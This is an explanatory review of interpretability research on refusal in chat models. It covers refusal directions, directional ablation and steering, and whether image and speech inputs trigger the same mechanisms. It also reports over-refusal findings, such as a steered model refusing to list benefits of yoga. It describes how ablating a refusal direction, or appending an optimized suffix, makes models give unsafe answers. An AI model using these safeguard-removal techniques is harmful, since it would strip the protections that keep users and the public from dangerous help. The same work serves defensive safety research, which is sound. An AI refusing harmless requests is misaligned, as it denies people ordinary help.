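# Where refusal is computed in language models, and whether images, speech and other added inputs trigger it

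## What is refusal, and how do non-text inputs enter a language model?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a short apology and sometimes with a reason. Developers train models to refuse so that they don't help with violence or crime. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have partly traced refusal to particular directions, units and layers. Most of that work used typed requests. Many chat models now also accept photographs, speech and video, and they often refuse harmful requests less in these forms than in typed text. Researchers don't yet fully know how far such inputs activate the mechanisms that produce refusal in text. The answer affects which defences carry over to these inputs and which must be rebuilt.

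### Safety training and how researchers score refusal

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text over a web-scale corpus. Refusal mostly comes from later training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) names the methods that developers usually combine in that phase. In supervised instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that score well under a learned model of human preferences, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. If the data include harmful requests whose preferred answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. This training adds no rulebook or filter to the network, so the same weights produce both refusals and other answers.

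The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests a model declines, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it wrongly declines. The refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that declined every request would have a refusal rate of 100%.

Deciding what counts as a refusal is difficult, and studies use different methods. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase matching doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmful, so they added a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) instead gives the request and the response to a judge model, Claude Opus 5. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level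 Intervention* (2026) samples 25 answers per prompt, grades them with the StrongREJECT rubric, and keeps only prompts that the model either refuses at least 80% of the time or answers at least 80% of the time.

These methods can disagree. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the model had to answer a question about a request with "No" or "Certainly", and plots the share of "No" replies as a refusal rate. A reader objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer, and the researchers acknowledged that they may have measured something shallower than a true refusal. With images, a model may also misread the picture and describe something innocuous. It has then neither refused nor complied, but phrase matching counts the answer as compliance.

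### From a typed request to the decision token

A tokenizer first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training, and works with vectors from then on.

The embedding becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds to it, in two steps. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as layer $l$ begins,

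$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

Only the attention step moves information between positions. It computes a weighted mix of information from position $i$ and earlier positions, and adds the result to the vector at $i$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

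Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that opens the user's turn, closes it, and opens the assistant's turn. The last marker is the decision token. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the residual stream at that token, and an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Several findings suggest that these markers influence refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that instruct models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are removed. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety decisions in various aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that hidden states at the assistant marker cleanly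 separate harmful from harmless content in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. However, a decision may be easy to read at one position even if the network formed it at another. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) locates the most active construction of refusal just after a key word or phrase inside the request, and treats the end of the prompt as a competing site. Locating the decision is harder still in models that write out long reasoning before answering, because hundreds of tokens can separate the template from the refusal.

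In this architecture, the content of an image or recording can change the first word of the answer only if attention carries information from it to the decision token.

### Three routes for images and sound

The most common route for non-text inputs puts two extra networks in front of the language model, or backbone. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one per patch, and a connector converts each vector to the same length as the backbone's embeddings. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the influential early example, LLaVA, which combines a CLIP image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a single projection matrix as the connector: $\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}_v$, where $\mathbf{Z}_v$ holds the encoder's output and $\mathbf{H}_v$ the vectors that go into the backbone. These vectors join the text embeddings in one sequence,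 which the backbone processes as usual. Speech can take this route too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a speech encoder with one billion parameters and an adapter with about 100 million, which together produce one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, or 125 vectors for ten seconds of speech.

Cross-attention, the older alternative, keeps the image out of the token sequence. Extra layers inside the backbone let each text position draw on the image vectors and add the result to its own residual stream. The Llama 3 team used this design for vision but not for speech. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer et al., 2025) describes insertion into the sequence as the dominant approach today, with new interest in cross-attention for live video because its memory use stays nearly constant as frames accumulate. The choice of method affects where researchers studying refusal can look for a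 harm signal. An inserted image has its own token positions, and every later layer rewrites the vectors there, so researchers can look for the signal at those positions. With cross-attention, the image has no token positions and the backbone's layers do not update its vectors, so its influence appears only in what is added at text positions.

The remaining route is the fused token stream, in which the same network processes text, image and audio tokens together from the first layer. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, describe the version with discrete tokens. A quantizer, trained beforehand and then frozen, replaces each piece of an image with the nearest entry from a codebook, and developers add the codebook's entries to the model's vocabulary. Chameleon, an early model of this kind, has 8,192 image codes in its vocabulary and represents each image with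 1,024 tokens. The whole backbone then trains from the first step with a single objective, predicting the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image.

The label "natively multimodal" describes how a model was trained, so it can't be used to infer how non-text inputs enter the model. An and colleagues apply the word "native" to Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, which both use a separate image encoder, because the encoder's features feed a backbone trained jointly on several kinds of input. Whether such training closes the refusal gap is a separate question that has to be tested.

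### Vectors that are not words

A typed token starts as one of the finitely many vectors in the embedding table, while a connector's output can be anywhere in the same space. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, calls these outputs "visual words". They do have the same length as token vectors, but the term is misleading because they need not match any vector in the table.

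In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured where image and text vectors become similar in GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They kept the model and an image encoder frozen and trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. They then compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, close to the end of the network.

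A vector can be far from the vocabulary and still carry meaning. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) searched for the nearest neighbours of visual tokens from 15 vision-language models among text representations. A judge model found 32% of the visual tokens interpretable when the candidates were entries of the embedding table, and 68% when they were representations of words in whole sentences, taken from inside the language model. Visual tokens at the input most resembled text representations from around layers 8 to 16, where the network has already combined a word's meaning with its context. The connector therefore seems to produce something closer to these partly processed representations than to word embeddings. This fits the analysis by Lee and colleagues, in which a simple classifier could already tell the main object from the background in the connector's output, and all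 78 layers of the backbone added very little to its accuracy.

A picture of a weapon can enter the language model with most of its meaning intact, yet be represented by vectors in a region that text safety training never covered. If the model computes refusal early in the network, that computation receives image vectors that still differ sharply from text vectors, whereas in later layers the two are much closer. The average similarity between image and text vectors cannot show whether an image will trigger refusal, because the two averages can point the same way even when the image vectors lack the one component that refusal depends on.

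### Safety training usually comes first

In an adapted model, developers attach the encoder to a language model already trained as a chat assistant. Liu and colleagues connected images to Vicuna, which already followed instructions. They first trained the projection matrix alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then updated the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, which included conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. These examples taught the model to discuss images but did not teach it to refuse any. Meta kept the Llama 3 language model unchanged throughout speech training. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the underlying language model and get little safety training of their own, partly because unsafe multimodal data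 are harder to collect. However, An and colleagues list SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, two datasets that pair harmful multimodal prompts with safe and unsafe responses.

Training a connector, the small network at the input, can change a backbone's behaviour even when the backbone's weights are frozen. Lee and colleagues trained their connectors on answers with an empty reasoning section, and this alone suppressed reasoning in the frozen backbones. With the reasoning mode switched on, only 19% of responses from the smallest backbone, Qwen3-4B, contained any reasoning on a visual benchmark, compared with 81% for the 14-billion-parameter version. A later round of reinforcement learning on the connector restored the reasoning. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on a connector to restore safe behaviour because, they write, what it conveys works like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt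 can override it.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Much of the evidence about refusal concerns directions in the residual stream. The standard way to find one is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} / \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert.$$

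Arditi and colleagues used 128 training requests of each kind. They computed a candidate for every layer and every template position after the instruction, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on held-out requests.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}.$$

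Suppose that activations average (3,1) for harmful requests and (1,1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2,0), so the unit direction is (1,0). An activation of (2.5,4) has a component of 2.5 along this direction, and ablation subtracts 2.5 × (1,0), which leaves (0,4). The second coordinate, which might carry the topic or language of the request, stays the same. The first coordinate becomes 0, while harmless requests average 1, so ablation does not turn the activation of a harmful request into that of a typical harmless one.

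Steering adds a vector while the model runs, whereas ablation removes a component. Adding (2,0) to the harmless average (1,1) gives (3,1), the harmful average. In practice, researchers ablate at every layer and position because a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer.

If the model refuses every harmful request in the sample and answers every harmless one, the difference of averages mixes harm with refusal. D'Incà and colleagues kept only requests that the model had actually refused or accepted, but all the refused ones still came from the unsafe set. The prompt pool of *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* separates harm from refusal better because it includes OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and sorts prompts by what the model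 did.

### Correlation and causation

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train on activations to predict a property such as harmfulness. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the harmful requests in the training set happened to be longer, the probe might be detecting length instead of harmfulness. Clustering activations, by eye or by algorithm, has the same limits.

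Sparse autoencoders give a finer description by rebuilding an activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary, roughly $\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j \mathbf{d}_j$, where each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a learned direction and most of the strengths $f_j$ are zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to split refusal directions into components and compare these across categories of request, but the split alone does not show that the components cause refusal.

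Causal evidence requires an intervention. If ablating a direction stops refusals, refusal depended on that direction in those runs, and if steering along it produces refusals, the direction was sufficient to trigger them. Activation patching is more selective, because it copies a value from one run into another. In the two-dimensional example, patching could replace only the first coordinate of (2.5,4) with the harmless value 1, giving (1,4). *Behavior Beyond Text* does the same with the projection in a run where the model can use tools, replacing it with the value from a run without them. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* patches whole windows of up to three layers and six tokens across 160 pairs of prompts, and counts how often the swap triggers a refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) works with single units. It silences those that patching has confirmed and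 then searches again, for three rounds, since one pass could miss units that matter only once others are silenced.

Interventions give only limited evidence of how a model computes refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a direction that tracks harm can also produce refusals, so a change in the output does not show what the direction represents. Adding a large vector can also push activations to values they never reach in normal use. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* presents its steering and ablation as tests of whether directions are relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal passes through them.

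With images, the choice of intervention also depends on whether the model already refuses. If it refuses a harmful picture, ablating the direction found in text can test whether that refusal relies on the same component. If it answers, there is no refusal for ablation to remove, so the informative experiment is to patch in the value from the typed version of the same request and see whether the model then refuses.

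## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

In many chat models, removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals of harmful typed requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies found other directions that also control refusal, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. One direction can therefore control refusal even though the model represents refusal in a more complicated way. In at least one recent model, however, researchers have not found any single direction that controls it.

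### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions as the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They used another 32 of each to choose one direction that reduced refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

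They then ablated the chosen direction while each model responded to 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these, but ablation lowered refusal rates and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless requests made them begin to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that the vector represented some sense of danger as well as a tendency to refuse.

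Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, because the models largely stop refusing without it, and sufficient, because adding it produces refusals. Neither result shows that the direction is unique. Removing it would stop refusal even if refusal also needed a second component, and adding it would cause refusal even if a different vector could do the same. The experiments covered only refusals of harmful requests. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof and note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

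They also have some evidence that the direction matters when nobody edits the activations. In the smallest Qwen model, they ended harmful requests with a string optimized to prevent refusal. The activations at the last token then aligned with the refusal direction about as little as they do for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the alignment high. They tested only one optimized string in one model, but the result shows that changing only the prompt can reduce both refusal and alignment with the direction.

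### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They started from a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

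The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful requests when $\mathbf{r}$ is ablated. The addition loss is low if the model refuses harmless requests when $\mathbf{r}$ is added. The retain loss penalizes ablations that change the model's answers to harmless requests.

Ablating the optimized directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the averaged ones, and it did less damage to the models' other behavior. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the averaged direction ablated and 56.7 with the optimized one ablated. Some of the damage therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction, and could be avoided while still removing refusal.

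Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ at once, and required every combination with non-negative weights to control refusal:

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

These combinations fill a cone. If $\mathbf{b}_1 = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf{b}_2 = (0,1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which contains (0.8,0.6) but not (0.8,−0.6). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small Qwen models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions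 levelled off at four.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, and ablating either weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because each layer computes its output from the whole residual stream, so removing one component changes what later layers write along another. The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

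They found several directions that came close to this condition and still controlled refusal, though the effect weakened as they added more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together prevented more refusals than ablating the averaged direction. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cone is, since all the directions in a cone could act on the same later computation. But the researchers trained all these directions on the same target answers, which they had generated with the averaged direction. Optimization can also find directions that affect refusal but that a model rarely uses. The researchers showed that changing the prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, but they had to optimize the text to do it.

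### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy. Four concern requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal.

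The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal from 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was 0.92 for crime and hate speech and 0.13 for general safety and incomplete requests. Sampling noise can't explain the differences between directions, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

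Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the unmodified model refused half of each. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both sets whichever direction was used, which makes differences between directions hard to see. At about a third of that strength, Gemma still refused over 90% of harmful requests with every direction, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where steering along it had almost no effect.

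The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human made it cite its own limitations in every refusal. The direction for incomplete requests made it call the request unclear in 76% of refusals, and the safety directions mostly produced warnings about harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety warnings.

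Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing a direction derived from safety requests eliminated most safety refusals in all three models, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in most non-safety categories. Gemma had originally refused all of these test requests, so it lost more than half of its non-safety refusals too, which suggests that the kinds of refusal overlap considerably. Llama and Qwen were tested on the same requests that Gemma had refused, so their figures don't show how much their own refusal rates fell.

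The refusals that survive could have a separate mechanism, or the safety direction could be a poor estimate of a direction shared by all refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives more direct evidence of separate components in Gemma-2-9B. It compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself. The directions for these two kinds of refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and ablating either direction selectively reduced its own kind. A shared mechanism with a badly estimated direction would not easily produce selective effects in both ablations.

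Ablation results can depend heavily on the requests used to compute a direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports two directions computed from the WildGuardMix dataset. On the same test set, ablating one removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, and ablating the other removed 75.8%. In the study's main results, a direction computed from all 11 kinds of request removed 81.1%. According to the detailed results, this was the best of five draws using a sampling method that favoured short questions and clear-cut refusals. A plain mixture, with three requests of each kind, removed 45.8% on average.

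Ablating a single direction is also a poor way to reduce over-refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating a general direction for harmful requests cut the refusal rate on those requests from 65% to 20%. The ablation removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. Mistaken refusals varied with the task and needed more directions to describe.

### Shared and specialised features

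*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also compares the 11 kinds of refusal by their sparse-autoencoder features, read at the decision token in three layers of Gemma. Each layer has its own dictionary of 16,384 features. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless ones that the model answered, then compared the top 1,000 features across kinds.

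Most of these features appeared on many of the lists. The researchers describe a core of features common to all 11 kinds, and specialised features that appear in only one or a few. They estimate the core at about 880 features in each layer, but it can't be that large, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. The overlap is still large, with any two lists sharing at least 731 features. Part of this overlap may arise because most of the lists used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison.

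Steering with these features also produced refusals. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each kind and added the result to the residual stream. In Gemma, this raised refusal rates to between 71% and 100%, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. The researchers conclude that the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features.

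The specialised features correspond to particular topics or styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers, short replies saying that the model doesn't understand, and requests to transcribe audio. The core features are harder to interpret. GPT-4 labelled one of them as a feature for harmful public messages when shown one set of examples, and for unsupported media when shown another. Such a feature might track something broader that these requests have in common, or the labels might only reflect the examples that GPT-4 saw.

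Some features become active only when others are suppressed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for a small set of features whose removal stopped refusals. They found 110, but 77 were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter. With all 110 removed, the model gave harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful requests. With only the 33 active features removed, it did so for 43%. They concluded that removing the active features had switched on dormant ones, which then restored refusal. A feature can therefore contribute to refusal even if it is inactive when the model runs normally.

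### Transfer between languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction is specific to English by translating harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all of them, which suggests that the direction does not depend on English wording. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in nearly every language, across three models.

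The exception was Yoruba, in which the models already answered most harmful requests. Removing the English refusal direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, while adding it instead lowered compliance to 28%. The model could therefore refuse in Yoruba, but harmful Yoruba requests often didn't trigger refusal.

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel. The languages differed mainly in how well the activations separated harmful from harmless requests. On a standard measure of separation, where higher is better, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. They argue that weaker separation gives a weaker refusal signal. But separation alone can't predict how often a model refuses. The same model scored 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests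 in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with three languages that have fewer speakers or less training data. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance with English requests from 5% to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction reduced compliance with Bashkir requests to 72%, the opposite of the expected effect.

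This failure probably results from how researchers compute the direction. If a model rarely refuses in a language, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests contains little information about refusal. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the refusal mechanism still works to some extent in these languages. The same two questions apply to images: whether the input activates the refusal direction, and whether activating it artificially still causes refusal.

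### Transfer to models without attention

State-space models update a running summary at every token instead of using attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction from the transformer Llama 3.1 8B would work in the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B.

The two models use different internal coordinates, so copying the vector across unchanged would mean little. Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best matched their activations:

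$$\min_{\mathbf{Q}} \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbf{Q}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the two models' activations on prompt $i$. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map to create a useful direction that was not there before.

Falcon-Mamba gave harmful answers to 10.5% of harmful requests before any intervention. This rose to 44.0% when Bosco and Srinivasan removed the rotated Llama direction, close to the 41.5% they got by removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Using a general linear map instead of a rotation gave 36.5%. Removing a random direction did not cause a similar rise. They also tested RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2, which combines state-space and attention layers. The table shows the share of harmful requests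 that received harmful answers.

| Target model and site | No intervention | Rotated Llama direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The 54.7% result for RWKV-6 is weaker than it looks, because removing a random direction also disrupted many refusals. Another limitation is that the researchers fitted the rotation using both harmful and harmless prompts, which in itself tends to line up the contrast between the two. But they also tested categories of harm that they had left out of the fit. In the hardest of these, a probe carried over from Llama scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the two models organise harmful content in similar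 ways, beyond the examples used in the fit.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A refusal direction transferred between English and Chinese within one such model, LLaDA-8B, but did not work as a general refusal direction across different types of model.

### How one control can act on a complex representation

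A simplified example shows how different refusal directions can have the same effect under steering but not under ablation. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 0.5. The second coordinate indicates an unsafe request, and the third an unclear one. Safety refusals lie along (1,1,0) and refusals of unclear requests along (1,0,1), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

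Adding three times either vector raises the first coordinate by 3, so both cause refusal, though the model would give different reasons. Removing the safety direction moves an unsafe request at (2,2,0) to (0,0,0), and the model answers it. An unclear request at (2,0,2) moves to (1,−1,2), and the model still refuses. A weaker unclear request at (0.8,0,0.8) moves to (0.4,−0.4,0.8), where the first coordinate is below the threshold, so the model answers. Removing the safety direction therefore stops the safety refusal but only one of the two refusals of unclear requests, much as in the study of 11 kinds.

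The first coordinate represents the shared core of features, and the other two represent the specialised ones. In this example, adding enough of any vector with a positive first coordinate will cause refusal, so steering successfully along many directions is weak evidence for many separate mechanisms. Ablation is more informative because it can leave some refusals in place.

In a real model, the first word of the answer may create a similar bottleneck. Many reasons for refusing lead to the same few openings, such as "I" or "As an AI", and the rest of the answer usually follows from the opening. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared cases where a small model refused with cases where it gave a wrong answer. An autoencoder split the refusal direction into features, but only one of them, which makes the opening word "As" more likely, had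 the causal effect.

A single direction may not control refusal in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Removing a direction computed at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of refusals while keeping the output coherent. Removing one computed at the last reasoning token stopped none. Removing one averaged over the whole reasoning text stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent.

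In a reasoning model like GPT-OSS-20B, the decision to refuse may build up over many tokens, so that no single direction controls it. But a better direction may exist, because the study tried only three ways of computing one, and in Gemma two directions from the same dataset had very different effects. Researchers testing a text refusal direction on images should first confirm that it controls refusal of typed requests in the same model.

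## Which parts of the model produce refusal, and what do they respond to?

In a simple account of refusal, the model represents harm at the tokens of the request, attention carries that information forward, and later layers write a refusal signal at the decision token. Researchers have found support for each step, but no experiment described here traces the same request through all three. The account also omits that dozens of components help write the refusal signal, that models differ in what activates it, and that it can respond to things other than harm.

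### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues included harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the decision token. At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by harm, with answered harmful requests closer to refused harmful ones. At the decision token, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused, and answered harmful requests were closer to harmless requests that it answered.

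Difference-in-means gives a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the decision token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. That figure alone is weak evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because vectors from different token positions can differ for other reasons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson) reports a similarity of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B between the harm direction and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the last instruction token, the similarity was 0.98, largely because the prompts used to compute them overlapped.

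Steering gives better evidence, though not by counting refusals, since either direction can cause them. Zhao and colleagues instead placed each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The slides for their study show these replies:

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
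|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". "No" is the wrong judgment but sounds like a refusal, so the refusal direction seems to favour words of refusal regardless of how the model judges the request. The harm direction changes the judgment itself.

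The result doesn't hold in every model. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first test reversed 23%, but a stricter test with matched vector lengths and a random control reversed none and pushed replies towards "safe".

Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of their harmfulness. A model can therefore stop refusing instructions that it still represents as harmful. The researchers used this representation to build a detector called Latent Guard.

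### When a harm direction tracks punctuation

A harm direction can also reflect something trivial about the wording. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed one for one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, using the last token of the instruction as Zhao and colleagues had. They measured how far each of several thousand prompts lay along the direction, and how much of that variation the identity of the last token could explain.

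In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the reading, so two prompts with the same final token got almost the same reading regardless of the request. The likely cause is that 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the difference in averages picked up how the sentences ended. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5%, and the researchers don't know what the direction tracked.

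The final token of the instruction explained less of the variation along the refusal direction, between 19% and 57%. Chang and colleagues also compared pairs of models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The model whose activation was further along its refusal direction on a given prompt also tended to refuse that prompt more often, with a correlation of 0.58 after correction for noise. The correlation stayed the same when they compared only prompts with the same ending. For the harm direction, no such correlation exceeded 0.14 in size.

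These were small models, and the finding doesn't overturn the steering test, since a direction that tracked only punctuation should not change a model's answer about whether baking a cake is harmful. Readings from different models also still correlated at about 0.74 after the researchers removed the effect of the final token, so some shared content remained in the harm direction. But studies that measure harm only by projecting activations onto a direction need to match the endings of their harmful and harmless prompts. Otherwise a low reading for a picture might only show that the input ends differently from the typed requests.

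### How the signal reaches the decision token

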